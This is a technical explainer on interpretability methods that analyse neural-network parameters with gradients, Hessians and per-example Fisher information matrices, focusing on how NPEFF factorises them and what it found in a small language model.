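# Finding features in neural networks with Fisher information and loss curvature

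## Gradients, Hessians and Fisher information: what they measure in a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most of its methods analyze activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the network processes an input. A smaller group analyzes the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. These methods identify which small changes to the parameters alter the network's output or loss, and on which inputs.

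These methods rest on the hope that a network contains separable mechanisms and that any one input needs only a few of them. If so, a small change to one mechanism should affect only the predictions that depend on it. Derivatives measure this sensitivity, and the methods use gradients, the Hessian matrix and the Fisher information matrix, which come from optimisation and statistics.

### From parameters to a loss

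Write all the weights of a network as one long vector θ. Given an input x, a classifier computes one real number, called a logit, for each of C possible answers. In a language model the possible answers are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary, and there are usually tens of thousands of them. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

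Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was.

The cross-entropy loss on an example with correct answer y is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.303. Training lowers the average loss over a dataset.

The gradient on one example is the vector of first derivatives of that example's loss with respect to each weight. The Jacobian of the logits, J, is a matrix with one row for each of the C logits and one column per weight, and each entry is the derivative of that logit with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, the gradient equals Jᵀ(p − e(y)), where e(y) is a vector with a 1 at the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. J depends on the network and the input, and the prediction error p − e(y) also depends on the label.

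### Directions in activation space and in parameter space

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions in activation space, and the activation vector as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with m dimensions can have at most m perpendicular directions, but the small networks they trained stored more than m features, which is called superposition. For example, with two dimensions and five features that were each rarely present, the five directions formed a pentagon after training. Superposition causes interference, which means that reading off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

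Superposition explains why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and it motivates the sparse autoencoder, for some years the most popular tool in the field. In the standard form, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer vector of coefficients, and a penalty or a hard limit keeps most of them at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, which are the candidate features.

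The features that sparse autoencoders find may not be the network's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Each type explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. On activations from real language models, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 on an automated interpretability test). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random seed.

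These results are bad for sparse autoencoders, but they are a weak reason by themselves to study parameters instead. In the easier artificial setting, where all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the approach can work when its assumptions hold. A decomposition of the weights could also fail the same tests. The better argument is that even a perfect list of features would not explain the network's computation. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, point out that activations show which features a network extracts but little about the mechanisms that produce them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that without explaining a network in terms of its weights, it is hard to edit its algorithm precisely or predict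 how it will behave on a different kind of data.

A parameter direction is a vector with one entry per weight, along which all the weights can move together. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. They contend that a single vector in parameter space still implements the fact. In this picture, a mechanism matters for only some inputs. Moving the weights along the vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing the vector from the weights should change nothing on other inputs.

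Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, treat the two spaces as complementary, with activations as the information and weights as the machinery that reads, transforms and writes it. They point out that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition matches what the network does on real data. This is a fair objection to any method that looks only at the weights, but methods based on gradients and curvature partly avoid it because they evaluate every derivative at an actual input. Scale is a harder problem. Shi and colleagues note that demonstrations of parameter decomposition remain smaller than those of sparse autoencoders.

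### The Hessian

The gradient describes the slope of the loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the slope itself changes. For a small step d in parameter space, with g the gradient,

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

An eigenvector of H is a direction v for which Hv = λv, and λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, a step of size ε along it changes the loss by ½λε², in addition to the change due to the slope. The loss bends sharply upward along v when λ is large and positive, and downward when λ is negative. If λ and the slope are both near zero, v is a flat direction, along which the weights can move with hardly any effect on the loss.

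Because H is symmetric, it has as many mutually perpendicular eigenvectors as the network has weights. Mechanisms in superposition would not be perpendicular, so the eigenvectors cannot match them one for one. With a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so in practice researchers either approximate it or compute only its products with chosen vectors.

### The per-example Fisher matrix

The loss depends on the correct label, but an interpretability researcher may care about everything the network predicts. Suppose answers A, B and C are all plausible and the label is A. If moving the parameters in some direction shifts probability from B to C and leaves A's probability unchanged, the gradient of the loss has no component along that direction, even though the prediction changes. Matena and Raffel (2023) make this objection to methods that group examples by their gradients in *Uncovering Language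 Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, because the gradient of one log-probability captures only a small part of the predictive distribution.

The per-example Fisher matrix takes in the whole distribution. For each possible answer y, let g(y) now stand for the gradient of log p(y | x, θ). Then

F(x) = Σ p(y | x, θ) g(y) g(y)ᵀ

with the sum running over all answers. The probabilities come from the model, so the definition needs no label.

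What F(x) measures becomes clear from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when the two are identical. After a step d, the divergence of the new prediction from the old one is the average of log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + d), with y drawn from the old prediction. Expand the second logarithm to second order:

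log p(y | x, θ + d) ≈ log p(y | x, θ) + g(y)ᵀd + ½ dᵀH(y)d

where H(y) is the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y | x, θ). Now average over y. Since p(y)g(y) is just the gradient of p(y), the average of g(y) is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the first-order term vanishes.

For the second-order term, differentiating the logarithm twice gives H(y) = ∇²p(y)/p(y) − g(y)g(y)ᵀ. The first part averages to the second derivative of 1, which is again zero, and the second part averages to −F(x). The minus sign in front of the second logarithm cancels this one, leaving

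KL ≈ ½ dᵀF(x)d

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that the formula has a third-order error in d and holds to the same accuracy with the two distributions swapped. Because the approximation is local, meaning it applies only for small d, it isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of deleting part of the network.

For a softmax output the matrix has a compact form. The derivative of log p(y) with respect to the logits is e(y) − p, so g(y) = Jᵀ(e(y) − p), and averaging the products gives

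F(x) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. The vector Jd lists how much each logit moves, to first order, when the weights move by d, and dᵀF(x)d is the variance of those movements, with each answer weighted by its probability. A step that raises all the logits equally has zero variance and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The variance is large when a step moves the logits of two likely answers apart, and very small when both answers are very unlikely.

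Changing all the logits by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, which also limits the rank of F(x), the number of independent directions to which the prediction is sensitive. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) shows that the middle matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ always has a zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the vector of all ones. The rank of F(x) is therefore at most C − 1, where C is the number of classes. For a ten-class classifier with a million weights, at least 999,991 independent directions are flat on any single input. A language model with a billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has at most 49,999 independent sensitive directions per prediction, about 0.005% of the total.

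The bound follows mostly from arithmetic, and a network with no separable parts would also obey it, so it is weak evidence for sparse mechanisms. For a decomposition to be informative, the sensitive directions must recur across inputs in some orderly way.

### Where the Fisher matrix and the Hessian agree

On one example the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σᵢ (pᵢ − e(y)ᵢ) ∇²zᵢ

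The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits and treats the logits as if they were linear in the weights. The second part, the residual term, contains the curvature of the network's function, weighted by the prediction errors. For softmax with cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals F(x). Martens proves this equality for a wider class of output distributions. The equality depends on counting the softmax as part of the loss, because counting it as part of the network gives a different Gauss-Newton matrix.

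The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore agree whenever the residual term is zero. This is always true if the logits are linear in the weights. It is also true when the network fits the data perfectly, since every prediction error is then zero. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the gap between the matrices by the size of those errors. Errors can also cancel, so that the residual term averages to zero over many examples, if the labels for each input occur with exactly the frequencies the model predicts. This last condition is the relevant one for language models, because most texts have several reasonable continuations and no model can give the actual next token a probability near 1 every time.

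Even very simple deep networks have a residual term, because weights in successive layers multiply each other. For example, if the logit is z = ab, both weights are zero and the correct label is 1, then p = 0.5 and the Jacobian and Gauss-Newton matrix are both zero. But the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5. Raising both weights together lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it. The Fisher matrix cannot capture the negative curvature, because dᵀF(x)d is an average of squares and so is never negative.

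### Two weights and two inputs

A network with two weights is enough to show how averaging Fisher information over inputs can hide what is visible for a single input. Suppose the network has two possible answers and a single logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) the probability of the first answer. This is softmax with the other logit fixed at zero, and the Fisher formula reduces to F(x) = p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The weights are w = (0, 2.197).

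| Input | Logit | p | F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | diag(0.25, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 2.197 | 0.9 | diag(0, 0.09) |

The prediction depends only on w₁ for the first input and only on w₂ for the second. Each matrix has rank one, the maximum for two classes, and a flat direction.

If w₁ increases by 0.2, the approximation gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005 on the first input. The exact divergence is 0.00499, with p rising from 0.5 to 0.5498. The prediction on the second input does not change. The approximation is less accurate for larger changes. If w₁ increases by 2, it gives 0.5 on the first input, but the true value is about 0.43.

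The entry for w₂ (0.09) is smaller than the entry for w₁ (0.25), even though both weights change their logits at the same rate. The difference comes entirely from the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty. A small Fisher entry can therefore mean either that a weight is irrelevant to an input or that the model's prediction for that input is already nearly certain.

The average Fisher matrix is the mean of the per-example matrices over a dataset, here diag(0.125, 0.045). It has no flat direction, and it doesn't show that each input uses only one weight. A dataset with the inputs (0.81, 0.486) and (0.81, −0.486) has the same average to three decimal places, even though the prediction on each of those inputs depends on both weights.

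The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead of the model's distribution over answers, so each example contributes the outer product of its loss gradient with itself. For the second input, this changes the value from 0.09 to 0.01 if the label is the likely answer, or to 0.81 if it is the unlikely one. Kunstner and colleagues stress that, despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the labels do not come from the model. They also warn that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix defined above as the average Fisher.

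The average also depends on how common each kind of input is. If 99 in every 100 inputs are (0, 1) and the other is (1, 0), the average becomes diag(0.0025, 0.0891). The first weight then appears about 36 times less important than the second, although it is the only weight that matters for the rare input. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, argue that memorised training data behave like this in real networks. The loss curves sharply around each memorised example, but in directions that differ between examples, so averaged over a whole dataset, the loss is flatter in those directions than in the ones that many inputs share.

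## Factoring per-example Fisher matrices: how NPEFF works

A gradient gives some evidence about which weights a model's prediction depends on, so one way to look for mechanisms is to group inputs whose gradients point in similar directions. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* with a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). They conjecture that a language model learns discrete pieces of knowledge and skill, which they call quanta, and that a larger model learns more of them. NPEFF (non-negative per-example Fisher factorization) also compares inputs by their derivatives, but it allows a prediction to depend on several mechanisms.

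### Clustering gradients

The intuition behind QDG is that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, both gradients should have similar, nonzero entries for the weights in that module. Entries for weights that neither prediction uses should be close to zero. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example, leaving out the weights that translate tokens into activations and back, as well as the normalisation layers.
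2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. For every pair of examples, compute the similarity 1 − arccos(ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ)/π, where ĝᵢ and ĝⱼ are the two rescaled gradients. As *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* defines it, this is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Run spectral clustering, an algorithm that treats the similarities as links of different strengths and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.

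Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia language model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens on which the loss was below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%, and grouped them into 400 clusters. Many clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, and the correct tokens were various numbers. Most clusters contained predictions of the same token, though usually for a recognisable common reason.

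They also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 separate subtasks, where they knew the correct grouping. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But the cluster sizes fell too slowly with rank, following a power of about −1.1, while the subtasks' true frequencies followed a power of −1.4. So QDG distorts the grouping somewhat even when every example belongs to a single subtask.

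### Predictions with more than one cause

QDG puts each example in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if a single mechanism accounts for each prediction. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one mechanism, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if several mechanisms influence it. They describe their own assumption that the clustered tokens are monogenic as "likely unrealistic".

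Their data also count against it. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. If a prediction depended on one quantum, its loss should drop once, at the size where models begin to learn that quantum. Some tokens did this, but for most the loss improved at several sizes. This suggests that most predictions are polygenic, if quanta exist. As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, the loss would also improve gradually if models learned nothing discrete. They clustered only low-loss tokens, partly because they expected those to be monogenic more often, so their clusters cover only tokens the model predicts well.

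Even a better clustering algorithm would still miss whatever a single gradient leaves out. Take a model with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both currently zero, and three possible answers with these logits:

z(A) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

z(B) = −θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

z(C) = −2θ₂x₂

The weight θ₁ moves A and B apart, and θ₂ moves both relative to C. All the logits are zero, so each answer has probability 1/3.

On the input (2, 1), the prediction depends on both weights. The gradient of the log-probability is (2, 1) for A, (−2, 1) for B and (0, −2) for C. If the correct label is C, the gradient of the loss is (0, 2), so θ₁ appears not to matter. On the input (0, 1) with label A, the loss gradient is (0, −1). Both predictions depend on θ₂, but their loss gradients point in opposite directions, so QDG gives them a similarity of 0, the lowest possible value.

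If the label for (2, 1) is A instead, the loss gradient is (−2, −1). Its similarity is 0.85 to the input (1, 0) with label A, whose prediction depends only on θ₁, and 0.65 to the input (0, 1) with label A. Sorting the three inputs into two clusters would put (2, 1) with (1, 0), and the result would no longer show the influence of θ₂ on (2, 1). Choosing only confident predictions reduces the problem, because the other answers then share little probability, but it also excludes most of the predictions in which a language model spreads probability over several reasonable continuations.

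### From one gradient to the whole Fisher matrix

Matena and Raffel replace the gradient with the per-example Fisher matrix F(x). Like the Hessian, it is too large to write out, so they work with a smaller matrix G(x), which has one row for each answer and one column for each weight. The row for answer y is √p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), and multiplying out gives

F(x) = G(x)ᵀG(x)

For the input (2, 1) in the three-answer model, the rows of G are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −2), each divided by √3. The product GᵀG has diagonal entries (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2.667 and (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The off-diagonal entries are (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0. Both weights now appear, and the signs of the gradients no longer matter because GᵀG multiplies each row by itself.

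G is still too large for a language model because it has tens of thousands of rows, and each row takes a separate backward pass, the procedure that calculates a gradient. The original 2023 version of NPEFF ignored unlikely answers. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, it ignored those with a probability below 0.3%. The current version combines the answers at random before calculating gradients.

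To do this, Matena and Raffel define a vector q(x) whose entry for answer y is √p(y) · log p(y), and apply a stop-gradient to the first factor. The software then treats √p(y) as a constant during differentiation, so the gradient of the entry is exactly the corresponding row of G. Without the stop-gradient, the product rule would add a second term, and the row would be √p(y) · (1 + ½ log p(y)) times the gradient of log p(y). The factor in brackets is zero when p(y) is about 0.135, so an answer with that probability would have a row of zeros.

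Next they multiply q by a random matrix R with only m rows and differentiate the m resulting numbers. R is constant and differentiation is linear, so the result is RG, at a cost of m backward passes instead of one per token. The Fisher matrix becomes

(RG)ᵀ(RG) = Gᵀ(RᵀR)G

which is close to GᵀG if RᵀR is close to the identity matrix. Suppose, for example, that the entries of R are random signs divided by √m. Then RᵀR has ones on its diagonal, and its other entries average zero and are typically about 1/√m in size. With 64 rows that is 0.125, so the approximation is rough for any one pair of answers, but the errors have random signs and partly cancel.

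Matena and Raffel used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to test how many rows are enough. They matched each component from one run with the most similar component from another, based on how strongly the components applied to each question, and averaged the similarities. The average similarity to a 64-row run was 0.79 with 16 rows, 0.67 with four and 0.51 with one. They call the single-row result fairly similar, which seems generous. Two 64-row runs with different random starting values scored 0.88, and even unrelated components would score above zero because the numbers being compared are never negative.

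Sampling a few answers from the model's distribution would also give an estimate of F(x) that is right on average, but the sample would rarely include low-probability answers. A random combination includes every answer, which matters when the model assigns too little probability to the correct one. On CLINC150, a task with 151 labels for what a user wants, Matena and Raffel looked for components whose 16 strongest examples all had the same correct label but not all the same prediction. These made up 20.5% of components with random combinations and 11.3% with sampling.

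### Making the matrices small enough

The m rows for one example overlap a lot, so singular value decomposition (SVD) can reduce their number. SVD factors G as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and S is a diagonal matrix of sizes. In the product GᵀG, U cancels and leaves VS²Vᵀ, so SVᵀ can replace G without changing the Fisher matrix. Matena and Raffel then keep only the rows of SVᵀ with the largest sizes. On TriviaQA, reducing 64 rows to eight gave a similarity of 0.90 to the unreduced result, so the reduction mattered no more than changing the random starting values. Even one row gave 0.75. That row is the best single summary of the 64, which probably explains why it did better than the one random combination above.

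Each row still has an entry for every weight. Storing one row for each of 40,000 examples from a model with 360 million parameters would take about 58 terabytes. A second random matrix, P, therefore shortens the rows. At a length of 8,192, the same 40,000 rows take 1.3 gigabytes. P is mostly zeros, and each weight contributes to 32 entries of the shortened row on average. Storing only the nonzero entries of P would still take 32 times as much memory as the model, so the software regenerates them from a random seed each time.

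Random projections of this kind roughly preserve inner products. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.01, instead of 0, after projection to 8,192 dimensions. The projection keeps nearly all the information the factorisation needs, because the factorisation depends on the rows only through their inner products.

The last preparatory step is to divide each Fisher matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In early experiments without this step, Matena and Raffel found that the components fitted unusual examples, which they suspect had very large matrices that dominated the loss. Computing the norm takes little compute because the norm of GᵀG equals that of the much smaller matrix GGᵀ. Normalising also makes a nearly certain prediction, which has a tiny Fisher matrix, count as much as a finely balanced one.

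### The factorisation

Call the normalised matrix for example i Fᵢ. NPEFF looks for a set of directions hₖ, which all the examples share, and a coefficient cᵢₖ for each example and direction. It minimises

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σₖ cᵢₖ hₖhₖᵀ‖², with every cᵢₖ ≥ 0

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. Each hₖ is one component, and the rank-one matrix hₖhₖᵀ is its contribution to the Fisher matrix of any example that uses it. Matena and Raffel call hₖ a pseudo-Fisher vector. The coefficients say how much each component matters for each example, so an example with several large coefficients has a polygenic prediction.

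The reason for requiring non-negative coefficients becomes clear from the KL divergence. If αᵢ is the norm that was divided out, a small step d in the weights changes the prediction on example i by

KL ≈ ½ αᵢ Σₖ cᵢₖ (hₖᵀd)²

Every term is zero or positive, so the total change is a sum of contributions from separate components. With negative coefficients, the formula could predict a negative divergence, which is impossible.

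The directions need not be perpendicular, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. However, the objective does not penalise using many components for one example, so the algorithm does not enforce the hypothesis that each input needs only a few mechanisms.

The algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients and updating the directions. Write F̂ᵢ for the current reconstruction Σₖ cᵢₖ hₖhₖᵀ. The coefficient update is

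cᵢₖ ← cᵢₖ · (hₖᵀFᵢhₖ) / (hₖᵀF̂ᵢhₖ)

The numerator measures the prediction's actual sensitivity along hₖ, and the denominator measures the sensitivity given by the reconstruction. The coefficient grows if the reconstruction underestimates the sensitivity and shrinks if it overestimates it. Both quantities are sums of squares, or of squares multiplied by coefficients, so a coefficient that starts positive cannot become negative. The rule comes from non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique for splitting a table of non-negative numbers into additive parts.

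The directions follow ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size η:

hₖ ← hₖ + 4η Σᵢ cᵢₖ (Fᵢ − F̂ᵢ)hₖ

This turns hₖ toward what the reconstruction is missing on examples that use component k. Neither update requires the full Fisher matrices, because hₖᵀFᵢhₖ is the squared length of Gᵢhₖ.

Both updates also work on the shortened rows. The coefficient update uses only inner products, which the projection roughly preserves. The direction update only adds multiples of existing vectors, so projecting before the update gives the same result as projecting after it. If P preserved inner products exactly, the coefficients would be the same with and without it, and each shortened direction would be the projection of the full one.

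The coefficients start as random numbers between 0 and 1 and the directions as random noise. Matena and Raffel found that they had to freeze the coefficients at first and train only the directions. In their main experiments, they did this for 1,000 steps before 3,000 steps of joint training. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to every gradient, so hₖᵀFᵢhₖ is close to zero and the first coefficient update can push cᵢₖ to zero. The coefficient then stays at zero, because each update only multiplies it by a factor. The example also stops influencing hₖ, because cᵢₖ multiplies the example's contribution to the direction update. If this happens on every example, the component is dead for the rest of training.

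Matena and Raffel argue that the algorithm converges but don't prove it. The coefficient update never increases the loss, a small enough gradient step shouldn't either, and the loss can't fall below zero, so it should settle at some value, though not necessarily the lowest possible one. The loss never rose during their runs, and most of the improvement came early. On CLINC150, stopping after 110 steps instead of 4,000 cut the time from 649 seconds to about 18 and left the final loss less than 7% higher.

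Computing the Fisher matrices takes longer than factoring them. For SmolLM2, an open language model with 360 million parameters, computing the matrix for one trivia question took 2.3 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 40,000 questions take a little over a day, although the work can be split across several machines.

### Three matrices by hand

The three-answer model gives matrices small enough to factor by hand. Its Fisher matrices for three inputs are:

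| Input | F(x) | Frobenius norm | Normalised matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | diag(0.667, 0) | 0.667 | diag(1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | diag(0, 2) | 2 | diag(0, 1) |
| (2, 1) | diag(2.667, 2) | 3.333 | diag(0.8, 0.6) |

Suppose the directions are already h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1), and every coefficient is 0.5. For the input (2, 1), the true sensitivities along the two directions are 0.8 and 0.6, and the reconstruction gives 0.5 for both. The update multiplies the first coefficient by 0.8/0.5 and the second by 0.6/0.5, which makes them 0.8 and 0.6. For (1, 0) the coefficients become 1 and 0, and for (0, 1) they become 0 and 1. A single step makes the reconstruction exact because these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Other directions would take more steps.

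The factorisation has recovered one component for each weight, and it shows that two predictions are monogenic and one is polygenic. It also lets us estimate how much a small change to a weight will alter a prediction. If θ₁ increases by 0.1, the estimated KL divergence for the prediction on (2, 1) is ½ × 3.333 × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.0133, and the exact value is also 0.0133.

With the same coefficients but a wrong first direction, h₁ = (1, 0.2), the squared errors over the three inputs add up to 0.134. All of this error comes from the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), which use the first component. One gradient step with η = 0.1 changes h₁ to (0.974, 0.064) and h₂ to (−0.038, 0.992). The unwanted entry of h₁ has shrunk by two thirds, and h₂ has moved slightly away from the correct direction, which helps offset the remaining error. The total squared error falls to 0.017, and further steps would reduce it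 more.

The example works neatly because the two weights affect the answers in different ways. The off-diagonal entry of a Fisher matrix is the covariance, over the possible answers, of the logit changes that the two weights cause. θ₁ changes the logits in the proportions 1, −1 and 0, and θ₂ changes them in the proportions 1, 1 and −2. These changes are uncorrelated when all three answers are equally likely, so the off-diagonal entry is zero. If both weights instead raised A's logit and lowered B's by the same amount, the normalised matrix for an input that used them equally would have 0.5 in all four entries. The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce only the diagonal of that matrix. A single component along (1, 1) would fit it perfectly, and the algorithm would learn that component given enough such inputs. NPEFF can therefore merge two mechanisms that influence a prediction in the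 same way, even if they are separate elsewhere in the network.

### Bringing a direction back to parameter space

The factorisation returns shortened directions with a few thousand entries each, but to change the model along a component, a researcher needs a vector with one entry for every weight. If b is the shortened direction, the researcher needs to find a vector x with Px = b. This system has far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many vectors satisfy it.

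Matena and Raffel choose among them by compressed sensing, which picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. This favours sparse vectors, meaning those with few nonzero entries. Suppose a projection turns three weights into two numbers:

b₁ = x₁ + x₃

b₂ = x₂ − x₃

If the true direction is (0, 0, 2), which has one large entry, then b = (2, −2). Every solution has the form (−t, t, 2 + t) for some number t, and the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so the method recovers the true direction. But if the true direction is spread out, as in (1, 1, 1), then b = (2, 0), and the method wrongly returns (2, 0, 0), because its absolute values add up to 2 while those of (1, 1, 1) add up to 3.

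In practice, b is only approximate, so requiring Px to match it exactly would be too strict. Matena and Raffel instead minimise the sum of the absolute values of x's entries plus a heavy penalty on the mismatch between Px and b. Their solver alternates between reducing the mismatch and shrinking all the entries toward zero, and usually finishes within a few seconds.

It is doubtful that real components are sparse enough. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing is that recovering k large entries among n takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, so 8,192 measurements are enough to identify only a few hundred large entries among 360 million weights. Matena and Raffel observed that most entries of per-example Fisher matrices are very small, which partly supports the assumption. But many small entries can add up to a large total, and a mechanism spread over many neurons in several layers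 could easily involve more than a few hundred weights.

They test the recovered vectors by nudging the model along them, which disrupts the intended examples much more than random ones. This is good evidence that a vector is useful, but weaker evidence that it contains the right weights. For instance, multiplying b by Pᵀ gives a vector whose inner product with each gradient is about right, so to first order a nudge along it also affects the right examples. But with 8,192 measurements, this vector would be about 210 times too long, mostly in directions unrelated to the component. The weights that compressed sensing selects are therefore better seen as one small set of weights that can be used to act on a component than as the location of the mechanism.

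### G-NPEFF

G-NPEFF is a variant that takes less compute. It replaces G(x) with a single row, the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely answer, and keeps the rest of the algorithm the same. The matrix for each example is then like an empirical Fisher matrix, except that it uses the predicted answer instead of the label. On YAT, a task with ten topic labels, computing the gradient took 0.4 seconds per example, compared with 3.5 seconds for the Fisher matrix.

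Unlike QDG, G-NPEFF can assign several components to one example, and the sign of a gradient makes no difference. But it still uses the gradient for only the most likely answer. If a tiny change to the three-answer model makes C the most likely answer for the input (2, 1), the gradient is approximately (0, −2) and the normalised matrix is approximately diag(0, 1), so the component for θ₁ gets almost no weight. If A is the most likely answer, the gradient is approximately (2, 1), and the normalised matrix has approximately 0.8 and 0.2 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. The components (1, 0) and (0, 1) cannot reproduce the off-diagonal entries.

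The two variants are the same when there are only two possible answers, because the full Fisher matrix also has rank one and, once normalised, equals the matrix G-NPEFF uses. If their results differ on a two-label task, the difference must come from random starting values or the approximations. As the number of plausible answers grows, a single gradient leaves out more of the distribution, and Matena and Raffel found that G-NPEFF's components increasingly followed the predicted label.

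## What NPEFF found in language models

Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF mainly on the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, using four tasks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Task | What the model has to predict | Possible answers | Examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 60,000 | 512 |
| YAT (Yahoo Answers Topics) | The topic of a question | 10 | 100,000 | 2,048 |
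| CLINC150 | What a user wants from a virtual assistant | 151 | 23,700 | 512 |
| TriviaQA | The start of the answer to a trivia question | Whole vocabulary | 133,838 | 2,048 |

They compared NPEFF with G-NPEFF, a variant that takes less computation, and with four other methods. Gradient clustering used the gradient for the model's predicted answer. A sparse autoencoder had as many candidate features as NPEFF had components, with 32 active on each example. The other two methods used singular value decomposition, which SVD-G applied to the gradients and SVD-A to the activations. For each example, the sparse autoencoder and SVD-A used only the model's final activation at the last token of the prompt.

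### Two components and their top examples

The quickest way to get a sense of a component is to look at the examples with the largest coefficients. For component 20 on SST2, these are mostly reviews praising someone's work on a film, such as Al Pacino's performance in *Insomnia*. The model predicted "positive" for all of the top 128 reviews, of which 121 were actually positive and 106 mentioned a person by name.

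To find out which of these properties mattered, Matena and Raffel had Google's Gemini model rewrite the reviews. Making them negative cut the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, while removing the names cut it to 0.094, so the component depends heavily on praise and partly on names. But praise for a named actor or director is not always enough, because new reviews praising Quentin Tarantino's direction and Meryl Streep's acting had coefficients of zero. Shortening another such review raised its coefficient from zero to 0.120.

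Component 1040 on YAT applies to questions like "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" Replacing "favorite" with "least favorite" in the top questions reduced the average coefficient only from 0.259 to 0.196, while replacing it with "preferred" reduced it to 0.109. The component therefore seems to depend more on wording than on meaning. This is reasonable for this task, since a question about someone's least favorite song is still about music. Oddly, the plain question "What is your favorite song?" had a coefficient of zero. Component 207 or 2037 had the largest coefficient for plain questions like this one.

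A prediction can be sensitive to a component's direction even when that component's coefficient is zero. NPEFF's directions can overlap, so if component 207 already accounts for the sensitivity, the algorithm may give component 1040 a coefficient of zero. The coefficients describe how the factorisation divided up a Fisher matrix, and another division might fit almost as well.

### Human ratings

Two people and Gemini judged whether groups of five examples had a common theme. Half the groups were the top examples of a component and half were random. For YAT, the human raters answered "yes" or "maybe" for 78% of components and 3% of random groups. For TriviaQA, they did so for 90% of components and 1% of random groups. The two raters agreed on 89% of YAT groups and 93% of TriviaQA groups. Gemini found themes in 96% of YAT components, 88% of TriviaQA components and none of the random groups.

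The study covered 50 components per task, so the percentages could be off by about ten points, but the gap between them and the random groups is far too large to be noise.

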